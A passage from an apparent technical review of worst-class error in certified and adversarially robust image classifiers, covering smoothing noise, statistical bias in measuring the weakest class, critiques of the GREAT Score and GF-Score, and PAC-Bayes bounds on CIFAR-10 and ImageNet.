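| 16 steps | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

The standard deviation of the class accuracies rose from about 11 to about 20 points. Some increase is expected when the average starts low, since classes can't differ much if all are near zero. But this doesn't explain why cats and deer lost accuracy while the average rose by 12 points. In a wider network, the standard deviation rose much less, from about 15 to about 17 points.

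A larger σ in smoothing and a larger attack in adversarial training are both meant to make a model robust to larger changes. The growing gap in the experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues could therefore be another instance of what Ma and colleagues found. But more noise lowers accuracy in every class, whereas larger training attacks raised it for horses and ships.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

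An experiment to isolate the effect of voting would hold the network, the test images and the noise level fixed. It would compare each class's error on single noisy copies with its error after the vote.

Voting could matter a lot because it turns small differences between classes into large ones. Suppose there are only two classes, and a network correctly labels 45% of the noisy copies of every cat image and 55% of the noisy copies of every dog image. The majority vote is then wrong for every cat and right for every dog, so the gap in error between the classes grows from 10 percentage points to 100. Real images differ within each class, so the effect would be weaker, but it would be strongest for classes in which the correct label gets close to half of the votes on many images.

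To measure the effect of noise training, the experiment would also need a second network of the same design, trained without noise for the same length of time on the same images. Comparing the two on unaltered images, without a vote, would show whether noise training hurts cats more than other classes. The two networks should have similar average error, because the gap between classes in percentage points tends to widen as errors rise. Researchers could match the averages by giving the ordinary network fewer training images or making it smaller. If it then misclassified cats as often as the noise-trained network, the high error on cats could be explained without the noise.

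Removing dogs from the data would not show whether smoothing itself makes the cat class fail. It would make cats easier to recognize, but it would also change the shape of the region classified as cat, and either change could explain an improvement.

If a fixed noise level causes shrinking, adapting the noise to each image might reduce it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) tests a later method that uses more noise for images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set, and less where training images are crowded together, because boundaries are more likely to run through those areas. The table gives the standard deviation of the class accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight runs.

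| Base noise level | Same noise for every image | Noise adapted to each image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 0.25 | 9.7 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.50 | 12.2 points | 12.0 points |

Adapting the noise made no significant difference, but the test was weak because the noise hardly varied. To keep the certificates valid, the method limited the change in σ between two images to a factor of e^(0.01 × distance), or about 6% for images 5.5 apart. The paper proves that in high dimensions the noise can vary only slowly from one input to the next. The dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues allows much larger differences in noise, so measuring its class errors would be a better test.

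The fixed-noise column is also consistent with errors rising in all classes together. As σ rose from 0.12 to 0.50, the average error on unaltered images more than doubled, from 14.9% to 32.6%, while the spread between classes grew by about 60%.

Deterministic certificates offer the most direct comparison, because they involve neither noise nor a vote. Zhang and Evans used a training method with such certificates, and before they added penalties for mistakes on dogs, 57.2% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 had no certificate. So one class can have a high certified error without smoothing, though this figure alone doesn't show whether dogs did worse than other animals. The networks of Hu and colleagues certify the same kind of ℓ2 changes as smoothing does. If such a network and a smoothed classifier had the same average certified accuracy at the same radius, and cats were equally far behind in both,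 smoothing would probably not be the cause.

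## How reliably can worst-class error be measured?

Comparing how far cats lag behind under two kinds of certificate requires accurate class errors. For a smoothed classifier, chance affects these errors in two ways. The procedure estimates each image's certified radius from random noise, and the test set contains only a sample of the images a class could include. More computation reduces the error from the noise, but reducing the error from the test set requires more labelled images. This second error is usually much larger and tends to make the worst class look worse than it is.

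### Noise draws and test images

Cohen and colleagues call their published certified accuracies "approximate" because each certificate has a chance of up to 0.1% of being false. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each class has at most one false certificate on average. The chance that any of the ten classes has more than four is below 5%, so false certificates are unlikely to add more than 0.4 percentage points to any class's certified accuracy.

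The procedure also withholds some true certificates, because it uses a conservative lower bound on the vote share. With σ = 0.5, an image whose true vote share is 90% has a radius of 0.64. The procedure typically gives it about 0.63 with 100,000 noisy copies, but only about 0.55 with 1,000. Classes with many images just above the tested radius lose the most certificates, so using fewer copies can change the gap between classes.

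The error from the test set is harder to avoid. If a classifier's true certified accuracy on a class is a, the accuracy measured on n test images has a standard deviation of

√( a(1 − a) / n )

If a class's certified accuracy is 60%, the standard error is 1.5 points with 1,000 images of that class and 6.9 points with 50, so the 95% margins are about 3 and 14 points. Certifying the same 50 images again with more noise samples would not narrow the margin. Jin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 38% for their worst class, with a margin of about 3 points if they used the whole CIFAR-10 test set. If they had certified only 500 images, as Cohen and colleagues did for ImageNet, each CIFAR-10 class would have about 50 images and the margin would be about 13 points.

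### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

These margins apply to a class that someone has chosen in advance. The worst class is different, because researchers pick it for having the lowest measured accuracy, and part of the reason it came out lowest may be bad luck. Write aₖ for the true accuracy on class k and âₖ for the measured one. The lowest measured accuracy can't be higher than the measured accuracy of any class, so

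E[ minₖ âₖ ] ≤ minₖ E[ âₖ ] = minₖ aₖ

The two sides are equal only if one class would have the lowest accuracy, or tie for it, in every possible test set. Otherwise the measured worst-class accuracy is too low on average, so the measured worst-class error is too high.

The table shows the size of this bias for a classifier that is 60% accurate on every class. Its true worst-class accuracy is 60%, and the true gap between its best and worst classes is zero.

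| Test set | Expected lowest class accuracy | Expected gap between best and worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 1,000 images each (CIFAR-10) | 57.6% | 5 points |
| 10 classes, 50 images each | 49% | 21 points |
| 1,000 classes, 50 images each (ImageNet) | 37% | 44 points |

On ImageNet's validation set, this perfectly even classifier would appear to have a worst-class error of 63% instead of 40%. Worst-class figures from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

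The bias is much smaller when one class is clearly weaker than the rest. If the true accuracy is 38% on cats and at least 50% on every other class, cats will have the lowest measured accuracy in practically every full-size CIFAR-10 test set. Bias is mainly a problem for small test sets, datasets with many classes, and classifiers whose training has made accuracy nearly equal across classes.

### Intervals, split samples and corrections

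The safest remedy is to calculate a confidence interval for each class's accuracy, with the intervals wide enough that they are all likely to contain the true values. With ten classes and a 5% total chance of error, each interval can have a 0.5% chance of error. If all the intervals contain the true values, the true worst-class accuracy lies between the lowest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

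If the lowest of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has 576 certified correct images out of 1,000, the interval for its certified accuracy runs from about 53% to 62%. If the lowest ImageNet class has 19 out of 50, the interval runs from about 14% to 67%. The ImageNet interval is valid but too wide to help choose between two classifiers.

The width of the confidence interval for worst-class error depends mostly on the number of images per class, not the number of classes. Suppose a classifier had a measured error of 15% in every class, and a regulator wanted 95% confidence that no class had an error above 20%. This would take about 400 test images per class with ten classes, and about 900 per class with a thousand classes.

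Another remedy is to pick the worst class on one half of the test images and measure its accuracy on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen class's accuracy. But the chosen class may not be the true worst class. For example, if two classes have true accuracies of 50% and 55%, and 50 test images each, the lower of the two accuracies measured on all the images averages 48.0%, which is below the true minimum of 50%, while the estimate from splitting the images averages 51.8%, which is above it.

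On CIFAR-10, researchers can avoid the choice. Earlier studies have found cats to be the weakest class so often that a new study can name cats as the worst class before testing and report their error with an ordinary margin of error. It would still need the errors for the other classes, in case its method has made another class worse.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, correct the measure of inequality itself. They deal with models whose performance differs between social groups, and prove that many common measures of such differences are statistically biased. Their own estimator corrects the variance of performance across groups. On one real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple version of this kind of correction,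 which goes back to Cochran in 1954:

corrected variance = max( 0, observed variance − mean sampling variance of the groups )

If the class accuracies on CIFAR-10 average around 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the correction lowers the standard deviation only to 11.9 points with 1,000 images per class, but to 9.8 points with 50. It does not give a corrected accuracy for the lowest class. That would depend on how many other classes are nearly as weak, which is itself uncertain.

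For ImageNet, it may be better to measure accuracy on the worst tenth of classes (label CVaR with α = 1/10) than on the single worst class. A researcher could pick the 100 weakest classes using 25 images from each class, then measure their average accuracy on the remaining 25. That average would use 2,500 images and have a margin of error of about 2 points. It may still be slightly too high, because some of the chosen classes will not belong in the true worst tenth. Splitting the images is still necessary, because if a researcher used the same 50 images per class to pick the classes and measure their accuracy, the classifier that is 60% accurate on every class would appear to have about 48% accuracy on its worst tenth.

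### GREAT Score and GF-Score

Certifying enough images for precise class figures is expensive with smoothing, so a cheaper measure would be welcome. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed one that needs a single pass through the network per image. For an image x with true label y, the score is

g(x) = √(π/2) × max( f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x), 0 )

where f_j(x) is the network's confidence in label j, between 0 and 1. A cat picture with a confidence of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog" scores 0.81. A mislabelled picture scores zero, and the highest possible score is about 1.25.

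The GREAT Score of a network is the average of g over images from a generative model, a program that produces new pictures of a requested class. Li and colleagues describe it as a certified lower bound on the average size of the smallest ℓ2 change that would alter the label. Computing the score took about 0.01 to 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 4 to 61 seconds for a standard set of attacks.

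Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, average the same score separately for each class and calculate four indices from the class averages. They tested 22 networks (17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet) from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks networks by accuracy under attack. In the table, sₖ is the average for class k and s̄ is the mean of the class averages.

| Index | Definition | Range over the 17 CIFAR-10 networks |
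|---|---|---|
| Robustness Disparity Index | maxₖ sₖ − minₖ sₖ | 0.11 to 0.44 |
| Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|sᵢ − sⱼ\| / (2K² s̄) | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Worst-Case Class Robustness | minₖ sₖ | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score | s̄ − 0.5 × (maxₖ sₖ − minₖ sₖ) | 0.01 to 0.37 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when all classes have the same score and rises as the scores spread out relative to their mean. The last index can improve when one class gets worse and none gets better. In the highest-scoring network, lowering the score for automobiles from 0.654 to 0.621, the same as for trucks, would raise the index from 0.366 to 0.379.

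Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten. These results match the studies of class accuracy under attack. Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes more from the images than from the training method.

However, a class's score doesn't determine its error. The highest average score for cats in any network was 0.335, which could mean that 27% of cats got the maximum score and the rest were mislabelled, or that the correct label had a modest lead on every cat. The networks were also adversarially trained rather than certified, so the results don't show how uneven certified classifiers are across classes.

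### Which function the certificate covers

Li and colleagues base their guarantee on a lemma about averaging over Gaussian noise. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let H be its average under noise:

H(z) = E[ h(z + ε) ], where ε ~ N(0, I)

The lemma limits the change in H to at most √(2/π) × ‖δ‖ when z moves by δ. This limit applies only to the averaged function H, and h itself can jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points. Cohen and colleagues' certificate likewise applies to the smoothed classifier, not to its base classifier. But the GREAT Score is computed from the ordinary network, with no noise added to the image.

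The proof has a second problem. The lemma limits the effect of changing z, the random input from which the generative model makes a picture. The proof applies the same limit to a change in the picture's pixels, which the lemma does not cover. The proof also adds the same change to every picture, while an attacker can choose a different one for each.

A small example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose an image is a single pixel value between 0 and 1. The network labels values above 0.5 as A and all others as B, always with a confidence of 1. The generative model always produces 0.51 for class A and 0.49 for class B. The network's GREAT Score is 1.25, the maximum, but changing the pixel value by just over 0.01 can flip either label.

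The same formula would give a valid radius if each confidence were averaged over copies of the image with added noise of σ = 1. That would be a form of randomized smoothing, which requires many forward passes per image and has low accuracy at that noise level.

Li and colleagues tested their score on an adversarially trained network. For each of 20 generated images, they compared the score with the size of the smallest perturbation an attack could find that changed the label. The score was smaller every time. This suggests that it is often conservative for that network, but does not prove that it is a lower bound for every image or network.

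### Tuning the temperature

Both papers also adjust a temperature T, by which they divide a network's outputs before turning them into confidences. Changing the temperature changes the score, but it doesn't change the network's labels or the smallest change that alters a label, because dividing all outputs by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

When Shah and colleagues raised the temperature T from 1 to 2.70 on CIFAR-10, the score of one network (Ding_MMA) rose from 0.086 to 0.235 and that of another (Augustin_WRN_ext) fell from 0.526 to 0.330, although neither network's robustness had changed. With softmax, the usual way of turning outputs into confidences, a temperature close to zero pushes the confidence in the top label towards 1. Nearly every correctly labelled image would then score about 1.25, however close it was to the decision boundary. Tuning the temperature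 therefore does not preserve a guarantee, even if the network has one at its original temperature.

Li and colleagues chose the temperature at which their scores ranked networks in the order closest to the one given by the perturbations an attack found. They tried four ways of calculating the confidences, and the rank correlation with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Shah and colleagues avoided using attacks by choosing the temperature at which the scores best matched the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. They justified this by claiming that more robust networks tend to be more accurate, although their introduction describes a "fundamental tension" between robustness and accuracy.

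Tuning raised the score's rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 1.00 on ImageNet. Only five ImageNet networks were ranked, so the second improvement reflects just two adjacent networks swapping places. The score may still be useful for quickly finding classes that need proper certification.

### Are more robust networks less equal?

Shah and colleagues report that networks with a higher average score tend to have a larger gap between classes, and take this as new evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. Their own results for the other indices show the opposite. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their published figures for the 17 CIFAR-10 networks at the original temperature.

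| Measure | Rank correlation with the average score |
|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.90 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 |
| Score of the worst class | 0.93 |

As the average score rises, the gap grows, but the classes become more equal relative to their mean and the worst class nearly always improves. The gap can therefore be misleading, as the two extreme cases show. Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the "most fair" network, with a gap of 0.11, and Augustin2020 the "most disparate", with a gap of 0.43. Yet every class in Augustin2020 scores higher than any class in Wu2020. The lowest score in Augustin2020 is 0.218, for cats, while the scores in Wu2020 run from 0.047 for dogs to 0.158 for horses and trucks.

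On ImageNet, the worst class scored almost zero in all five networks, so the gap nearly equaled the best class's score. The gap grew from 1.13 in the lowest-scoring network to 1.23 in the highest-scoring one, while the Gini coefficient fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

If every class score doubles, the gap doubles but the Gini coefficient stays the same. However, the Gini coefficient depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Suppose one classifier has class accuracies of 90% and 95%, and another has 40% and 50%. The second classifier has the higher Gini coefficient when it is computed from accuracies, but the first has the higher one when it is computed from error rates.

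| Class accuracies | Gini coefficient of the accuracies | Gini coefficient of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 0.014 | 0.167 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.056 | 0.045 |

The first classifier is more equal when judged by accuracies and less equal when judged by errors, but its worst class is clearly better by either measure.

None of this refutes the finding of Ma and colleagues that stronger adversarial training can make a network less robust on cats while the average improves. They changed only the size of the training attack in a given network, whereas the 17 networks also differ in size, training data and method. A better network may do better on every class.

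### A margin of 0.07 and a margin of 0.41

Shah and colleagues deserve credit for calculating margins that hold for all classes at once, which few papers on class robustness do. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far the average of bounded values can stray from its expected value. With K classes and nₖ images in class k, the margin at 95% confidence is

√( π ln(2K / 0.05) / (4nₖ) )

For CIFAR-10, this gives ±0.069. In all 17 networks, the lowest class is within twice that amount of the next lowest, so the margins alone don't establish which class is weakest in any single network. In seven networks, the worst-class score is smaller than the margin. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most scattered scores possible, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Cats also appear repeatedly across networks, which is further evidence, though weaker than 13 independent results would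 be if all the networks were tested on the same images. They were if Shah and colleagues used the real test set, which seems likely because their scores nearly match those that Li and colleagues got from real images and are mostly lower than those from generated images.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, the same formula gives ±0.41 for each class and ±0.82 for the gap. In their appendix, Shah and colleagues give a margin of about 0.35 for the gap, which does not follow from their formula.

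Two ImageNet networks have a reported worst-class score of 0.000, described as "zero certified robustness" for at least one class. Given the margin of error, the true score could be as high as 0.41. Counting mistakes gives a narrower range. If a network mislabelled all 50 images of its worst class, its true accuracy on that class could still be up to 18%, after allowing for the worst class being picked from 1,000. The class would still be weak, but 50 images are too few to show that the network never recognizes it.

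The class with the lowest score in three of the five networks is n04525038 in ImageNet's numbering. Shah and colleagues identify it as "viaduct", but the number appears to belong to "velvet". A viaduct is large and distinctive, so a network that never recognized one would have a serious defect. But a picture of velvet may also show a dress or a cushion that has its own label, so some of the error may come from the labels, as with the sunglasses.

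### What a per-class report should contain

A paper can publish the necessary data in a table with one row per class. Each row would give the number of test images and how many had a correct label with a certificate at the chosen radius. It would divide the rest into wrong labels, abstentions, and correct labels whose certified radius was too small. From these counts, readers could calculate the average, the worst-class error, the gap between them, or any class-weighted error, and see why a class fails.

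The paper should also give the smoothing noise, the number of noisy copies and the permitted chance of a false certificate. The researchers should report the worst-class figure with an interval that accounts for the choice among all the classes, and state whether they chose the class before or after seeing the results.

Per-image results would let readers compare two classifiers on the images where they disagree. If the claim is about a training method, the paper also needs several training runs. Differences between runs may be large enough to change which class is worst, and neither the noise draws nor the test-set margin accounts for them.

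## Can worst-class error be bounded from training data?

Intervals from test images require labelled images that the network has never seen, and a rare class may have few of them. A bound calculated from the training images would avoid this problem. Training error is not such a bound, because networks do better on images they have trained on, and by different amounts in different classes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, compared class accuracies under attack for a CIFAR-10 network and found that the weakest class on the training images need not be the weakest on the test images.

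Learning theory bounds the error on new data by taking the training error and adding an allowance for overfitting. Jin and colleagues, in their paper on smoothed classifiers, derived a bound of this kind for worst-class error, but its value for any useful network is far above 100%. Testing the network on labelled images held out from training gives a much better bound.

### From class errors to a matrix norm

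The worst-class error is the largest column sum of the confusion matrix C, which has zeros on its diagonal. This sum is the 1-norm of C. A theorem limiting how far the 1-norm on training data can be from its true value would bound worst-class error directly. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012) considered this approach in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, but they had no concentration inequality for the 1-norm, which would limit how far a random matrix can be from its expected value in that norm. They had one for the spectral norm ‖C‖, which is the largest singular value of C and the greatest factor by which C can lengthen a vector.

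The two norms are related by

worst-class error ≤ √(K − 1) × ‖C‖

The bound follows from multiplying C by the vector that has a 1 for class j and zeros elsewhere. The result is column j, so its length is at most ‖C‖. At most K − 1 of its entries are above zero, and the sum of K − 1 numbers is at most √(K − 1) times the length of the vector they form. The published papers use √K, which is slightly looser.

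### The 2012 bound

The theorem of Morvant and colleagues belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing any data, the user chooses a prior P, which is a probability distribution over possible networks. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior Q. The theorem concerns the Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh network from Q for every input. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images, and for every Q at once,

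‖C on new data‖ ≤ ‖C on training data‖ + √( 8K / (m − 8K) × [ KL + ln(m / 4δ) ] )

Here m is the number of training images in the smallest class, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior Q from the prior P. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged and grows as the posterior moves away from it. The bound uses only the smallest class's size because each column is an average over the images of one class, and the column with the fewest images is the least certain.

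A majority vote over the networks is more sensible to deploy than the Gibbs classifier, which picks one network at random for each picture. But a label can win a vote among K labels with as little as 1/K of the votes, so each entry of the matrix can be up to K times as large for the vote as for the Gibbs classifier. With ten classes, a spectral norm of 0.1 for the Gibbs classifier guarantees only that the norm for the vote is at most 1.

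### From a random network to a smoothed one

Jin and colleagues avoid this factor of K by using a margin γ, the minimum amount by which the correct label's score must exceed every other label's score. The argument has four steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the network's weights. At least half of the time, neither this noise nor the smoothing noise may change any output by γ/8 or more, whatever the input.
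2. Keep only the draws of noise that meet this condition. If the smoothed classifier mislabels an image, every network with such weights gives the correct label a lead of less than γ/2.
3. Apply the 2012 theorem to these random networks, counting every lead below γ/2 as a mistake.
4. Go back to the smoothed classifier on the training images, and count a noisy copy as correct only if the right label leads by more than γ.

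At each change of classifier, the entries of the confusion matrix should only grow. The spectral norm of a matrix without negative entries cannot fall when an entry grows, so the inequalities can be chained together. The result, for a network with n layers of h units, is

worst-class error ≤ μ‖Cᵧ‖ + O( √( μ²K / ((m − 8K)γ²) × [ Φ + ln(nm/δ) ] ) )

Φ = B² n² h ln(nh) × Πₗ‖Wₗ‖² × Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²_F / ‖Wₗ‖²

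Cᵧ is the confusion matrix from step 4, μ converts the spectral norm into a column sum, and B is the maximum length of an input. Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, and ‖Wₗ‖_F is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The O(·) omits a constant. The published theorem uses the largest eigenvalue of Cᵧ instead of ‖Cᵧ‖, and this difference matters.

One step in the chain can fail. Suppose the smoothed classifier labels a cat "dog", but for one of the random networks the closest rival to "cat" is "deer". The mistake then moves from the dog row to the deer row. The cat column still has the right sum, but its dog entry is smaller, and the proof requires that no entry get smaller. Moving mistakes between rows can lower the spectral norm.

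The condition on the smoothing noise is also hard to meet. The proof makes the weight noise as small as necessary, but the user chooses the smoothing noise, and the proof doesn't show that it is small enough. Weight norms alone can't show this at the usual noise levels. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an image has a length of at most 55, and noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28. The proof covers only networks whose weight norms multiply to at least γ/(2B), because a network with a smaller product can't give any image a lead of γ. For the networks it covers, the weight norms give a bound of at least about γ/4 on how far this noise can shift an output, which is twice the permitted amount. The actual shift is probably smaller, since random noise seldom points in the worst direction, but someone would have to check this for each network and for all inputs at once.

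### Error without an attack

Even if the proof is sound, the theorem limits only the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier mislabels. It does not limit certified error at a given radius, which can be much higher. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 had a worst-class certified accuracy of 36% at radius 0.12, 14% at 0.5 and 2% at 1.0.

Two related bounds do allow for perturbations. The bound by Jin, Wu and colleagues covers worst-class error under any ℓ2 change of size up to ε. It replaces B² with (B + ε)² in Φ, which adds less than 2% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5. It applies to ordinary networks without smoothing, and its first term is the confusion matrix on the training images after the worst permitted change to each. Attacks find only some of the damaging changes, so the entries of a matrix measured with an attack may be too small, in which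 case the guarantee would fail. Certifying each training image would fix this.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove an error bound that holds within a certified radius for a classifier that takes a majority vote over predictions made with noise in both the weights and the input. The bound is for average error, not worst-class error, and it applies to two classes.

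| Bound | Classifier | What it limits | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morvant and colleagues | Random network | Spectral norm of the confusion matrix | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Smoothed network | Worst-class error | None |
| Jin, Wu and colleagues | Ordinary network | Worst-class error | Up to ε |
| Jin, Yi and Huang | Vote over noisy weights and inputs, two classes | Average error | Up to a radius that depends on the weights |

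None of the four limits the worst-class certified error of a smoothed classifier.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

Jin and colleagues describe the spectral norm of the confusion matrix as its largest eigenvalue. The two are equal for a symmetric matrix without negative entries, but a confusion matrix is symmetric only if, for every pair of classes, the classifier mistakes the first for the second exactly as often as the second for the first.

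Suppose a classifier labels 90% of cats "dog" and makes no other mistakes. Its confusion matrix has one nonzero entry, 0.9, off the diagonal. The square of this matrix is zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero. Its spectral norm is 0.9, and the classifier's worst-class error is 90%. The first term of the published theorem would be zero here, whatever the value of μ.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. If the classifier also labels 1% of dogs "cat", the largest eigenvalue is √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.095. The worst-class error is then 9.5 times the eigenvalue, although μ is supposed to be at most √10, about 3.2. Real classifiers' errors can be lopsided too. The classifier penalized in training only for mistakes on cats labeled dogs "cat" far more often than it labeled cats "dog".

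Restoring the spectral norm in the theorem solves this problem, and Jin, Wu and colleagues use the spectral norm throughout their version. The training method for smoothed classifiers also uses singular values in practice, so the mistake affects the theorem more than the experiments.

### How large is the conversion factor?

Both papers use simulations to argue that μ is close to 1. Jin, Wu and colleagues generated a million random confusion matrices for ten classes and found an average ratio of 1.06 between worst-class error and spectral norm, with a maximum of 1.16. Jin and colleagues generated 10,000 matrices for each of several sizes up to 100 classes, and the ratio got closer to 1 as the number of classes grew.

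This is expected if the entries of the random matrices all come from the same distribution. The column sums are then nearly equal, especially with many classes, and when they are exactly equal the ratio is never above 1. But equal column sums mean equal class errors, so such a classifier has no worst class. The table gives the spectral norm for ten-class cases in which the class errors differ.

| Class errors | Where the mistakes go | Worst-class error | Spectral norm |
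|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in one class, none in the others | One wrong label | 90% | 0.90 |
| 90% in one class, none in the others | Evenly over nine wrong labels | 90% | 0.30 |
| 60% in one class, 5% in the others | Evenly over nine wrong labels | 60% | 0.20 |
| 30% in every class | Evenly over nine wrong labels | 30% | 0.30 |

The second and fourth classifiers have the same spectral norm, but their worst-class errors are 90% and 30%. The third has a lower norm than the fourth but twice the worst-class error. With μ = 1.16, the highest value in the simulation, the first part of the bound would be 35% for the second classifier, below its worst-class error of 90%. Setting μ = 3 gives a guarantee for every ten-class matrix, and the second row shows that no smaller value is enough.

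For many robust classifiers the true ratio is smaller. The spectral norm is never below the mean of the class errors, so the ratio can't exceed the worst-class error divided by that mean. One adversarially trained network that Jin, Wu and colleagues tested had an average error under attack of 47.5% and a worst-class error of 76.8%, so its ratio on those images is at most about 1.6. The conversion is loosest when a classifier does well on every class except one, which is also when the average is most misleading and a limit on worst-class error would be most useful. Because the bound applies to new data, the true ratio can't be calculated from the training matrix.

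### Images in the smallest class

The quantity under the square root has m − 8K in its denominator, so the theorem gives a bound only if the smallest class has more than 8K training images. Morvant and colleagues call this condition "not too strong a limitation", but few standard image datasets meet it.

| Dataset | Classes | Smallest class must have more than | Training images in the smallest class |
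|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 800 | 500 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1,600 | 500 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8,000 | 732 |

Jin, Wu and colleagues ran experiments on all four datasets, and Jin and colleagues ran experiments on the first and third, so no theorem supports the training method on most of the datasets.

Generated pictures don't get around the condition, because the theorem requires training images from the same source as the images in use. The network that Jin and colleagues adapted for Tiny-ImageNet had trained on 50 million generated pictures, about 250,000 per class if evenly divided. Applied to those pictures, the theorem would bound the error only on further pictures from the same generator.

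### A value for the bound

Neither paper on worst-class error gives a numerical value for its bound. The figures below come from applying the formulas in their proofs to CIFAR-10 with δ = 5%.

Before the O(·) notation hides the constants, the allowance for overfitting is

μ × 4 × √( K / (m − 8K) × [ KL + ln(3m / 4δ) ] )

This is the version in the adversarial paper. The version for smoothed classifiers has an extra factor of √8, which its proof doesn't need. Even for a network that has learned nothing, so that KL is zero, the allowance is 60 percentage points of error with μ = 1 and 181 points with μ = 3, the value that always works. The extra factor of √8 raises the allowance to 171 points even with μ = 1, so the lemma published for smoothed classifiers could not give a limit below 100% for any CIFAR-10 network.

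A trained network has a divergence far above zero. Both papers take a prior centred on zero weights and a posterior centred on the trained weights, with the same Gaussian noise around each. The divergence is then

KL = Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²_F / (2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the weight noise. Because the noise must not change any output by γ/8, s has to be tiny. In the proof for smoothed classifiers it is

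s = γ / ( 228 n B √(h ln(4nh)) × βⁿ⁻¹ )

with β the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms. Real weight norms would be needed for an exact value, but a lower limit follows without them. The Frobenius norm of a layer is at least its spectral norm, and βⁿ must be at least γ/(2B). Together these give

KL ≥ 6,498 × n³ h ln(4nh)

The table uses this most favourable case, and μ = 1.

| Network | Divergence, at least | Allowance for overfitting, at least | Training images per class for an allowance of 1 |
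|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 10 units | 2.3 million | 272 | 364 million |
| 3 layers of 100 units | 124 million | 2,000 | 20 billion |
| 110 layers of 16,384 units | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

An allowance of 1 already means 100 percentage points. The last row represents ResNet-110, whose early layers have 16,384 outputs and which Jin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the theorem covers only plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

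Real networks would do worse than the table shows. If the spectral norms multiply to 1 and γ is 0.1, the value Jin and colleagues used in training, the divergence is about 1.2 million times the lower limit, and the allowance is about 1,100 times what it would be at that limit.

Setting every constant to 1 and dropping the logarithm outside Φ greatly reduces the allowance for small networks, but it is still at least 2.8 for three layers of 100 units and over 12,000 for the 110-layer network. A sharper version of the same argument would therefore need a different way to measure the effect of weight noise, not just better constants.

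### Bounding each class separately

Some of this looseness comes from treating all the classes as one matrix. Morvant and colleagues also quote the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem for a single error rate. They state it for two classes, but it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can be applied to the images of one class at a time. Allowing each of the K classes a chance of error of δ/K gives, for all of them at once,

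kl(êₖ, eₖ) ≤ ( KL + ln(2K√mₖ / δ) ) / mₖ

where êₖ is the training error on class k, mₖ is the number of training images in that class, and

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This approach doesn't require a spectral norm, a conversion factor or at least 8K images. The table compares it with the 2012 theorem for random networks that classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly.

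| Divergence | Limit on worst-class error, one class at a time | Limit on spectral norm, 2012 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 9.7% | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 63% | 9.0 |

The limits in the last column still have to be multiplied by μ. The 2012 theorem covers the pattern of mistakes as well as their number, but worst-class error doesn't depend on that pattern.

*Controlling Confusion via Generalisation Bounds* (Adams et al., 2022) proves PAC-Bayes bounds for several types of error at once. The bounds hold for every weighting of the types, including weightings not considered during training. Worst-class error is the highest weighted average of the class errors, so these bounds should cover it too.

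Better inequalities don't produce a useful bound if the divergence is calculated from weight norms. For the smallest network in the earlier table, that divergence is 2.3 million, and the bound for a single class would round to 100%. A more promising approach is to search for a posterior with low divergence and calculate the bound numerically. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 for the average error of networks with random weights, and got bounds below 100%. Extending their approach to a smoothed classifier would again require a way to turn a bound for random weights into one for fixed weights.

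### Setting images aside

The simplest limit comes from labelled images that the network did not train on. If there are n of them in each class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

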